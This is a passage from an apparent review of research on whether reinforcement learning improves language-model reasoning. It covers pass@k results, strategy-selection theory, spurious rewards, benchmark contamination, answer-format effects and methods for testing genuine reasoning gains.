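In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. One copy learned by reinforcement learning and another by imitating expert searches for the same 200 questions. They then gave each model 64 attempts per question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt.

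| 100 questions of each kind | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without the tool | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| A second search that depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On questions with dependent searches, the original model was slightly ahead with one attempt, at 36.3% to 33.5%, but the trained model moved ahead with more attempts. Yue and colleagues saw the reverse in mathematics. However, the trained model's four-point lead comes from five questions gained and one lost. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. The advantage over imitation is better supported, since only the reinforcement-trained model solved nine of the questions, while only the imitating model solved one.

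Zhai and colleagues say that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, but they attribute this to useful strategies from the original model becoming more common. The trained agent still needed only the usual two rounds of searching, but they led to a correct answer more often. Both descriptions can be true when "can do" means succeeding at least once in 64 attempts.

### How training changes the choice of strategy

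In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026; a different group from the Cheng and colleagues who built the Guru dataset) offer an explanation for both the gains and the losses. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on about 48,000 mathematics problems collected by Huan and colleagues, and another copy of Qwen on those problems plus 5,000 coding problems.

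Training on mathematics raised Qwen's scores on LiveCodeBench from 29.4% to 35.3% and on the science test GPQA from 42.4% to 47.3%. But its scores fell from 66.2% to 59.6% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and from 30.9% to 22.7% on a test of tool use. Huan and colleagues had seen no loss on IFEval with the same base model and problems. In one tool-use case, the trained model made the correct request, then invented further exchanges and repeated the request, which made the answer wrong. Gemma's scores moved in the opposite direction on several tests, rising nine points on tool use and falling two on GPQA.

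The researchers then gave the models 1,024 attempts per problem. These are Qwen's results:

| Test | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, math | Pass@1024, base | Pass@1024, math | Pass@1024, math and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 | 95.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 98.5 |
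| CodeContests (contest programming) | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 60.5 |
| BoxNet (a puzzle from *REASONING GYM*) | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 | 67.0 |

Pass@1 rose everywhere except for Gemma on BoxNet, but pass@1024 rose in some cases and fell in others. The clearest rise in pass@1024 was on BoxNet, where the base model seldom succeeded. Gemma's pass@1024 also rose there, from 16% to 30%. The AIME changes after math training are only two problems each and aren't statistically significant. On GPQA, the base model's 100% may be largely due to guessing, and the trained model's drop to 97.5% probably came from consistently giving the same wrong answers, not from a loss of knowledge.

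Results on single problems give firmer evidence. In one programming problem, the task is to sum the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the list first. After training on math and code, the model failed every time because its programs were too slow. On another problem, about switching on lamps, successes rose from 0 to 74. On an area problem from AIME 2025, they rose from 0 to 24 after training on math alone. These changes are far too large to be sampling noise, so training can make a model start solving some problems and stop solving others.

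Cheng and colleagues compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after math training, using 16 responses per question from each model. A language model described the main idea of each response and grouped those that shared the same one. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. On one programming question, the base model used three approaches, while all 16 of the trained model's responses used one of those three, a binary search.

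Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses took a route that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On another programming question, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model used binary search in 11 of 16 responses. The base model may still take these routes occasionally, since a route it takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being missing from 16 responses. Comparing a second set of base responses with the first would show how many unseen routes turn up without the extra training.

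### Choosing a strategy, then carrying it out

The theory that Cheng and colleagues propose divides a response into a strategy $z$ and an answer $y$. For a problem $x$, the model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out:

$$\pi(z,y\mid x)=\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z).$$

Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that solve training problems more likely. How far this carries over to a new task $x'$ depends on its similarity $c(x',x_i)$ to each training problem $x_i$. With $\pi_0$ for the model before training and $\pi_t$ for the model at a later point,

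$$\pi_t(z\mid x')\;\propto\;\pi_0(z\mid x')\prod_i\left[\frac{\pi_t(z\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z\mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x',x_i)}.$$

Each strategy's probability on the new task grows or shrinks by the same factor as in training, adjusted for similarity, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 100%.

In this invented example, a model has three strategies and trains on a single problem, which it can solve only with an equation. A new task has a similarity of 1 to the training problem.

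| Strategy | Training problem, before and after | Factor | New task, before | New task, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up an equation | 40% → 80% | 2 | 30% | 71% |
| List every case | 40% → 16% | 0.4 | 50% | 24% |
| Extend a pattern | 20% → 4% | 0.2 | 20% | 5% |

For the equation, 30 times 2 gives 60. The other two strategies give 20 and 4, so the equation's share is 60 out of 84, or 71%. Suppose the model always carries out a suitable strategy correctly. Its success rate then rises from 30% to 71% on a word problem that needs an equation and falls from 50% to 24% on a puzzle that can be solved only by listing every case, even though it knows the same strategies as before. With a similarity of 0.5, the success rates would change less, to 51% and 38%.

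If training continues long enough, the model ends up using only the strategies with the most support from similar training problems when it faces the new task. In the example, it would always solve the word problem and never solve the puzzle. Where several strategies have equal support, reinforcement learning keeps them in the base model's proportions. SFT strengthens only the strategies in the solutions the model is trained to copy, which is another reason it would cause more forgetting.

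The same mechanism can raise or lower pass@k, so a rise on BoxNet and a fall on AIME 2024 don't require different explanations. If the chance of choosing a necessary strategy doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from 64% to 87%. So pass@1024 depends mostly on problems that the model solves about once in a thousand attempts, and small changes in how often it chooses a strategy can determine whether it solves them.

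The proofs rely on strong assumptions:

- The model chooses from a fixed, finite list of strategies, which all tasks share.
- Its internal description of each problem stays the same during training, and the descriptions of different training problems don't overlap. (The proofs also work if they overlap in part, as long as none is a combination of the others.)
- The model can learn to answer every training problem correctly once it has chosen a suitable strategy.
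- Training proceeds in very small steps, with a KL penalty close to zero.
- For the results on pass@k, a suitable strategy always leads to a correct answer.

The assumption that matters most for this dispute is that the list of strategies is fixed. The theory therefore shows that the observed gains don't require new strategies, but it can't show that training never creates any. Cheng and colleagues also infer strategies from written solutions and don't measure the similarities inside the models, so the theory explains a gain or loss more easily than it predicts one.

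They also used the theory to explain how scores grow with longer training. Two simple curves fitted the first 200 steps about equally well. In one, each doubling of computing power brings the same gain, and in the other the gains eventually level off. The researchers then continued training to 350 steps, which took nearly twice the computing power. Math scores mostly followed the predictions, while coding and planning scores were less regular. Scores for the model trained only on math stayed closer to the steady-gain curve, but scores for the model trained on math and code had begun to level off.

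### Why transfer doesn't settle the dispute

Whether training teaches a model new methods is a separate question from whether its gains transfer to other subjects. A model that sets up equations more often may do better in chemistry, finance and engineering, and perhaps on every test, without having learned a new method. A model could also discover a new algorithm for one kind of programming problem and improve at nothing else.

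Transfer to other subjects can therefore occur alongside a fall in pass@1024, so broad gains are not evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion. After training on mathematics alone, Qwen answered 46% of the GPQA science questions correctly on the first attempt, up from 37%, but it now failed a few questions on all 1,024 attempts.

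## Scores that rise without better reasoning

Training can raise a score by making a model choose good strategies more often, but it can also raise it in ways that are no use outside the test. For example, in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but gave out rewards at random, so a wrong answer was as likely to earn one as a right answer. (They are a different group from the Shao and colleagues who wrote *DeepSeekMath*.) The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

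Random rewards often did not improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, some of these models got worse, and Qwen's gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025. The review lists three competing explanations: Qwen had already seen the test problems, the training algorithm amplifies habits the model already has, or random rewards help any model that is strong enough. It treats the question as open because the studies used different models, prompts and training settings.

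### Remembered problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for contamination by giving models only the first part of each test problem. For example, when given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question about when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power word for word, and then solved it. Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question. The table shows how often each model exactly reproduced the rest of a problem from its first 60%.

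| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When given only 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly. In the same test on LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model, it answered 2% correctly. This is very strong evidence that the model had been trained on much of MATH-500, but it doesn't show that memorization caused the gains from random rewards.

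To test that, Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a generator of arithmetic problems that no model can have seen. It combines whole numbers up to 100, and their fractions, squares and cubes, into expressions with between one and 20 steps. The answers often have many decimal places, so a model would almost never earn a reward for being exactly right. The researchers therefore rewarded closeness. For a model's answer $a$ and the correct answer $b$, the reward is

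$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 200, an answer of 190 earns 0.475.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 problems and tested on 300 others. With correct rewards, it improved steadily, and its average reward ended higher than the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding the model for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

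Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500. Their experiment does show that a model can be good at mathematics and still not benefit from random rewards. But leakage isn't the only difference between the two tests. Competition problems can usually be solved in several ways, so a change in the model's usual approach could help with them but do little for a long calculation.

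Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorized answers inside a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Shao and colleagues had trained with false rewards. When Yan's team restored parts of layers 18 to 20 to their state before that training, accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 problems that the team counted as leaked, but stayed at 70% on a set of LiveMathBench problems.

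However, Yan and colleagues counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would include any problem the model had only learned to answer in the right format. The untrained model also scored 78% on these problems in the layer experiment, although by definition it had failed them all, so many of the original failures were probably due to chance or formatting. Yan and colleagues also treated Minerva as contaminated because scores on it rose sharply, but Qwen could complete almost none of Minerva's problems in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

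A later experiment gives a better idea of how much memory contributed. Yan and colleagues trained a detector to recognise when the model was recalling an answer, and weakened 50 neurons whenever the detector fired. This removed 19 of the 128 new successes on MATH-500. Some of the gain on that benchmark therefore seems to come from remembered answers, but this method accounts for only 15% of the new successes. The detector never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

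### Habits that random rewards amplify

Shao and colleagues instead attribute the gain to a habit the model already had. Even before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often worked through problems by writing Python-like code, though it couldn't run it. Random rewards raised the share of such solutions from 65% to over 90%. Accuracy rose with that share during training, according to *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an article on the experiment. If this model does better when it writes code, writing code more often would raise its score without teaching it anything.

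On average, random rewards push each token's probability up as much as down, so it isn't obvious why they should strengthen any habit. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's limit on each round of updates, usually a fifth of a token's probability in either direction. Above the upper limit, rewards stop pushing the probability up, but penalties still push it down. Below the lower limit, the opposite happens.

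In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, whose effects roughly cancel out. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit can affect it, so on balance its probability rises. Random rewards would therefore make a model more likely to do whatever it already does most of the time.

This would strengthen both remembered answers and a habit of writing code, since both consist largely of tokens to which the model already gives high probability. Wu and colleagues use the same mechanism in their explanation. The two groups disagree mainly about what the training strengthens.

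Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, doubt that the limit matters. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the limit affected only about one token in a thousand, and they calculate that its effect was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the training signal. That doesn't show the limit is unimportant, because a small bias adds up over many updates while random pushes tend to cancel out. Their experiment is more convincing. Random rewards often still improved the model after they removed the limit, so the limit can't be necessary for the gains. With the limit in place, the model's score sometimes fell.

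### Does the model have to be strong?

Chen and colleagues argue instead that random rewards help strong models because most of their attempts are right, so fewer wrong attempts get rewarded by accident. A weaker, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model didn't show similar gains. A Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long solutions rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training without the limit broke down. They present this gain as evidence against contamination, but also say that both the original Llama and the model that wrote the solutions show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

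Their mathematical argument also falls short. Suppose $n$ of $G$ attempts are right. Before scaling, correct rewards would give the right attempts a total advantage of

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}.$$

Chen and colleagues show that random rewards reduce this advantage by exactly the same amount on average, so right answers have no average advantage, however strong the model is. The reduction is also the same for 2 right attempts out of 16 as for 14. The argument may explain why training is smoother when a model gets nearly everything right, but not why the model's score would rise.

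Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that the starting model matters in a way that its accuracy doesn't capture. They used checkpoints of OLMo 2, whose developers publish copies of the model from throughout its pretraining, and tested them on newly generated grade-school arithmetic problems:

| Checkpoint | Score before | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
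|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of general pretraining | 2.5 | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| After 5 billion tokens of more selective data | 13.5 | | 26.8 |

The average gain of 26.8 points from random rewards came from four of eight runs, which reached between 59% and 77.5%. A gain this large was also unusual among the 12 checkpoints from this last stage of pretraining. The average change at the other checkpoints was as low as a loss of 11.8 points, and only three of the 12 gained more than 10 points on average.

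To separate the effect of the model from the quality of its responses, the researchers trained the two later checkpoints in the table on identical responses with identical random rewards. The later of the two gained more, whichever had written the responses. With its own responses, it gained 13.7 points on average, compared with 2.9 for the earlier checkpoint. Both had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by accident, so that can't explain the difference.

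Leaked test questions can't explain the gains either, because the problems were new. But the later checkpoint had just trained on data chosen partly for tasks of this kind. Mao and colleagues suggest that the model already had the ability to solve the problems but couldn't yet use it reliably. They propose training with random rewards to detect such abilities.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%. Neither version contained problems to solve, so the model can't have been practicing arithmetic. It may simply have become more consistent at working step by step, or at giving its answer where the grader would find it. The researchers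 acknowledge that the change could be this shallow.

### Answers in the wrong form

Earlier sections described scores far below chance, which suggested that graders couldn't read the answers. The same problem affects the random-reward result. The usual experiment presents each question to Qwen2.5-Math-7B in a chat template, although the model was never trained to chat. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model did much better without the template, and that most of the apparent gain from training only brought it back to that level. The follow-up post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, without any training.

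Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found similar problems in most of seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. The scores these papers reported for models before training were well below those published by Qwen or measured in standardised tests. Some of the trained models scored lower than their starting models do when tested properly. The comparison isn't always fair, because some of Qwen's published scores come from prompts that include solved examples, but a method that improves reasoning should at least beat a better prompt.

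Grading software can also be wrong. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found that a widely used grading program accepted only about 70% of the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions (*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, 2026). They worked with the program's developers to fix the error.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from format. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and graded it both strictly and leniently. Strict grading, like the training reward, required a correct answer inside a tag or box, while lenient grading accepted a correct answer anywhere it could be found.

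| Model | Strict | Lenient | Answers in the required form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| After a short training run | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |
| Before training, with formatting features strengthened | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |

The model's accuracy more than tripled by the strict measure but rose by 3.3 points by the lenient one, well within the margin of error. On one grade-school problem, the model gave the correct answer, 7, both before and after training, but only the trained version put it in a tag.

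The last row comes from an experiment by Du and colleagues, who used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which a person can interpret. The features that training strengthened most were ones that respond to arithmetic signs, mathematical notation and breaks between steps. Strengthening these features by hand in the untrained model produced about the same gain as the training had.

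Training on the grade-school problems of GSM8K also raised scores on the harder MATH-500, by 13 points under strict scoring but only three under lenient scoring. Most of the strict gain therefore came from learning the answer format.

Training for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate did more, bringing the lenient score to 40.8%, against 30.0% for the untrained model in that comparison. These percentages fit a test of 120 problems, so the gain would be about 13 problems, and some of it could be chance. The strict score was also 40.8%, because by then the model nearly always used the required form.

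In another of their comparisons, format explains only part of the gain from training. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised an untrained model from 39.6% to 74.8% on GSM8K, close to the 76.0% that the trained model scored without examples. On MATH-500, the untrained model reached only 45.2% with examples, while the trained model scored 61.4%.

Du and colleagues also examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29 at least once, and on average 23.5% of its attempts were correct. Training therefore made it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. This is weak evidence about harder mathematics, because the problems were few and all came from an easy test.

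### How much leakage it takes

Finding test problems in a model's training data doesn't show how much they raised its score. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this by pretraining models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text that included between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With up to ten copies, the models scored about as badly as with none. With around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly perfect.

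The largest model trained on about 7 billion tokens, so 100 copies of the 1.4-million-token test set made up about 2% of its data. For the smallest model, the copies made up about a fifth. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to practically zero. The models had memorized the solutions and learned no mathematics they could use on other problems.

Ten copies may do more harm in a larger model. Even one copy made the reference solutions much easier for these small models to predict, though not enough for them to write out a whole one. Larger models memorise more easily, and one that can already solve part of a problem might need to recall only a little of the solution. The experiment can't test this, because the clean models solved almost nothing.

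Later training changed the effect in several ways:

- More pretraining on fresh text diluted it. Clean models became better at predicting the test solutions, while heavily contaminated ones became worse.
- SFT on MATH's separate training problems helped models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test set. It hurt those that had seen more, because they forgot the memorised solutions faster than they learned to solve new problems.
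- Sampling more randomly when the model answered also weakened recall. With 1,000 copies, going from always choosing the likeliest token to sampling in proportion to the model's probabilities cut scores by a factor of about 40. Longer solutions suffered most, since one wrong token can throw the model off course.

The SFT result makes the evidence on forgetting and the alignment tax harder to interpret, because a benchmark score may fall after tuning when the model has lost memorised answers but still reasons as well as before. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, which seems to have had the opposite effect on Qwen by making memorised answers easier to retrieve.

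### Earlier results on Qwen models

Much of the evidence on reinforcement learning comes from Qwen models tested on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Wu et al. and Yan et al. found signs of contamination in Qwen3 as well as Qwen2.5. A gain on these tests is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning unless it clearly exceeds the gain from random rewards or a better prompt. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends making this comparison routinely.

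The doubts are greatest where models appeared to get better at mathematics after training on something else. Yin and colleagues raised a Qwen3 model's MATH-500 score by training it on chat requests, and Yang and colleagues raised another Qwen3 model's score by training it on science, logic or puzzles. None of these gains was much larger than the one Shao and colleagues got from random rewards, though they used a different model. We therefore can't tell from the MATH-500 scores whether this training taught the models anything about reasoning.

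Contamination can also make a base model look more capable than it is. When Yue and colleagues gave base models hundreds of attempts at AIME 2024, some of the correct answers may have come from memory. That would make it harder for any trained model to outscore the base models.

Remembered answers are less of a concern for other results. Lu and colleagues generated their questions about cause and effect, so the models can't have remembered the answers. In experiments by Huan and colleagues, SFT on mathematics problems made Qwen3-14B worse at following instructions, while reinforcement learning on the same problems did not. Leaked problems don't explain that difference. Correct rewards did better than random ones on MATH-500 and also on newly generated arithmetic, whose answers the model couldn't have remembered.

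## How to test whether reasoning has improved

A higher score after tuning can come from luck, memorized problems, practice with the type of question or better reasoning. Each test rules out only some of these explanations, so a convincing claim that reasoning has improved needs several.

### Repeated runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can score differently each time it takes a test. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times on the same mathematics tests, changing only the random seed, which determines these choices. Pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, varied by 5 to 15 points. The paper calls these figures standard deviations, but most of the standard deviations for AIME in its main results are between 2 and 8 points, so the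 larger figures may be gaps between the best and worst runs.

Small tests make the problem worse. A year's AIME benchmark has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. For a model with a 50% chance of solving a typical problem, the standard error of a single run is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{30}}\approx 0.091,$$

or about 9 points. If two such models each take the exam once, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points. One would have to lead by about 25 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

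Repeating the exam removes only part of this uncertainty. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, scored 28.7% on AIME 2024. The same formula gives a standard error of 8.3 points, but the model's scores varied from run to run by only 4.8, because it almost always solves some problems and almost never solves others. Averaging ten runs, the minimum that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend, reduces the 4.8 to 1.5. About 6.7 points of uncertainty remain because the exam could have contained 30 other problems, and only testing on more problems reduces that. (Some of it cancels out when two models take the same exam.)

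Test settings also affect scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, changed scores by up to 15 points. Switching hardware changed them by up to 8 points on AIME 2024. One model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under standard conditions, with ten runs for each AIME and three for MATH-500. These are some of the scores before and after training:

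| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 | 84.9 → 85.1 |
| FastCuRL | DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | 28.7 → 36.3 | 22.3 → 27.0 | 84.9 → 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
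| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 |
| OpenThinker (SFT) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 | 77.1 → 88.3 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues did not reproduce the gains of 10 to 15% that Open-RS's developers had reported. They found robust gains in only one of the models trained with reinforcement learning from the distilled 1.5B model, DeepScaleR. They suspect that another, FastCuRL, overfitted to older exams, although its gain on AIME 2025 is more than twice the standard error over ten runs.

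Reinforcement learning helped base models more. But Qwen's alignment-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well as Oat-Zero on most tests, and Oat-Zero's gain on AIME 2024 disappeared on AIME 2025. This is consistent with the base model having memorized some of the 2024 exam. Open-Reasoner-Zero beat Qwen's alignment-tuned model on five of six tests.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also conclude that SFT generalises better than reinforcement learning. However, OpenThinker and several of the other SFT models were trained on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, so their advantage may come more from DeepSeek-R1 than from SFT itself.

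Testing the same model repeatedly rules out a score that was high by chance, but only repeating the training can show whether the training run was lucky. Repeated testing also doesn't detect memorization, because a model that has memorized an answer can give it every time.

### New and altered problems

The simplest way to rule out remembered answers is to write new problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this with GSM1k, a test set written in the style of GSM8K. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) instead turned existing GSM8K problems into templates, so that a program could change the names and numbers.

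*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reprints a GSM-Symbolic problem about a 60-foot dolphin with 16 remoras attached to it, each 12 inches long. A quarter of the remoras leave, and the task is to give the combined length of the rest as a percentage of the dolphin's length. The remaining 12 remoras total 12 feet, so the answer is 20%. A new version might have a 50-foot dolphin and 20 six-inch remoras, half of which leave, making the answer 10%.

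When a test question is rewritten with new numbers, a model that has memorized only the original answer will fail, but one that has memorized the steps will pass. Awkward new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so a small drop in the score doesn't prove that a model had memorized the original.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore also includes changes that make the original method fail. For each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, twelve PhD students wrote one new version that the original method can solve and one that needs a different method. Huang, Guo and colleagues are a different group from the Huang and colleagues who studied safety training.

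In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the harder version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore be in the middle, which is true of a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the harder version wrong in 10 of 20 attempts, and in about three of those 10 it treated the problem as the original one.

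The results for five of the 18 models, in percentages, show how much the type of change matters:

| Model | Original problems | Same method works | New method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

MetaMath's results are an example of memorization. The model solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's training set, but only 7% of the modified versions that the same method would solve, and 5% of the original problems from the test set. Most other models lost little when the method stayed the same, whereas an earlier test of this kind found relative drops of 58 to 80% in older models.

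The drop in the last column is harder to interpret because the students deliberately made these problems more difficult. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% of them to memorized methods or assumptions. The rest included ordinary mistakes, which harder problems would cause anyway. In a tuning experiment, comparing gains is more useful than comparing drops. If training raises the score by 15 points on the original problems and by 12 on the versions that require a new method, memorized methods can't explain most of the improvement.

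*REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) swaps the answer to a problem with one of the numbers in it. In the dolphin example, the reversed problem would give the original answer, 20%, and ask for the length of each remora. Google's Gemini 3 Flash writes each reversed problem in natural language and then solves it. The researchers keep the problem only if Gemini's answer matches the hidden number.

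Zhao and colleagues tested 20 open models. On GSM8K, 15 did worse on the reversed problems, with Llama 3.1 8B falling from 52% to 41%. Many models also failed reversed problems after passing the GSM-Symbolic versions. But on AIME 2025, 14 did better on the reversed problems, and Gemma 3 12B rose from 14% to 46%. They suggest that low starting scores and the small number of problems contributed to such jumps. The reversed AIME problems may also have been easier, since a small number from the original question is easier to guess than an AIME answer, which can be anything up to 999.

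A more direct sign of memorization is a model giving the original answer to the reversed problem. In one case, a model correctly worked out the new answer, −1, but rejected it because it was negative and gave the original answer, 20. Models rarely made this error, giving the original answer to 2.9% of reversed MATH-500 problems and 1.4% of reversed GSM8K problems. The rate for GSM-Symbolic was 1.8%, so reversing the problems didn't make this error more common.

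Remembering a solution may matter less for stronger models. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, reworded university-level problems and had experts grade their proofs. An AI research tool found online solutions for 88 of the problems and none for another 126. The models' pass rate was only 1.1 percentage points higher on the 88, which isn't a significant difference.

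But the study used so few problems that it could easily have missed an advantage of five points. The search also couldn't show what was in the training data, since many of the problems came from textbooks. The result is good evidence against a large advantage from published solutions on this test, but we can infer little from it about smaller models on MATH-500.

### Equal preparation

Practice with a type of question can also raise a model's score, even if the model hasn't seen the test itself. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) points out that some developers include question-and-answer data in pretraining, or choose their data by how much it improves benchmark scores. This makes comparisons between models misleading, although it isn't cheating. It is like comparing two students' exam scores when only one of them has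 practised on past exams.

Researchers compared 56 base models and found that those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 19 on GSM8K, after adjusting for pretraining computation. The newer models' lead disappeared once the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material, about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K.

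To check whether practice with the test format explained the newer models' higher scores, researchers gave copies of older models this practice. This created a gap between the copies and the originals similar to the one between newer and older models. Giving both the copies and the originals further practice closed the gap. The researchers also rewrote the questions from two tests on which newer models had shown no special advantage, using the multiple-choice format of MMLU. The newer models then pulled ahead, which suggests that their advantage came from practice with the format rather than from remembered questions.

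Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models equal practice on each of 24 benchmarks. On average, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before the practice and about 88% afterwards. For the two mathematics benchmarks, agreement rose from about 78% to 92%, so unequal practice had caused much of their disagreement.

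To test whether tuning has improved reasoning, a researcher can give the base model and the tuned model the same practice on the test's type of question, then compare their scores. If the tuned model still scores higher, practice alone is unlikely to explain its lead.

If the lead disappears, the conclusion is less clear. Practising on 600,000 math problems is itself extensive math tuning, so the base model may have learned the same reasoning the tuned model learned earlier. The practice could also harm the tuned model, as when fine-tuning on short answers makes a model less likely to reason at length. Putting the same few solved examples in both models' prompts is a gentler form of preparation, but it may not give them enough practice. Fine-tuning also requires practice data, which many benchmarks lack, and access to the model that some companies don't provide.

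### Tasks outside mathematics

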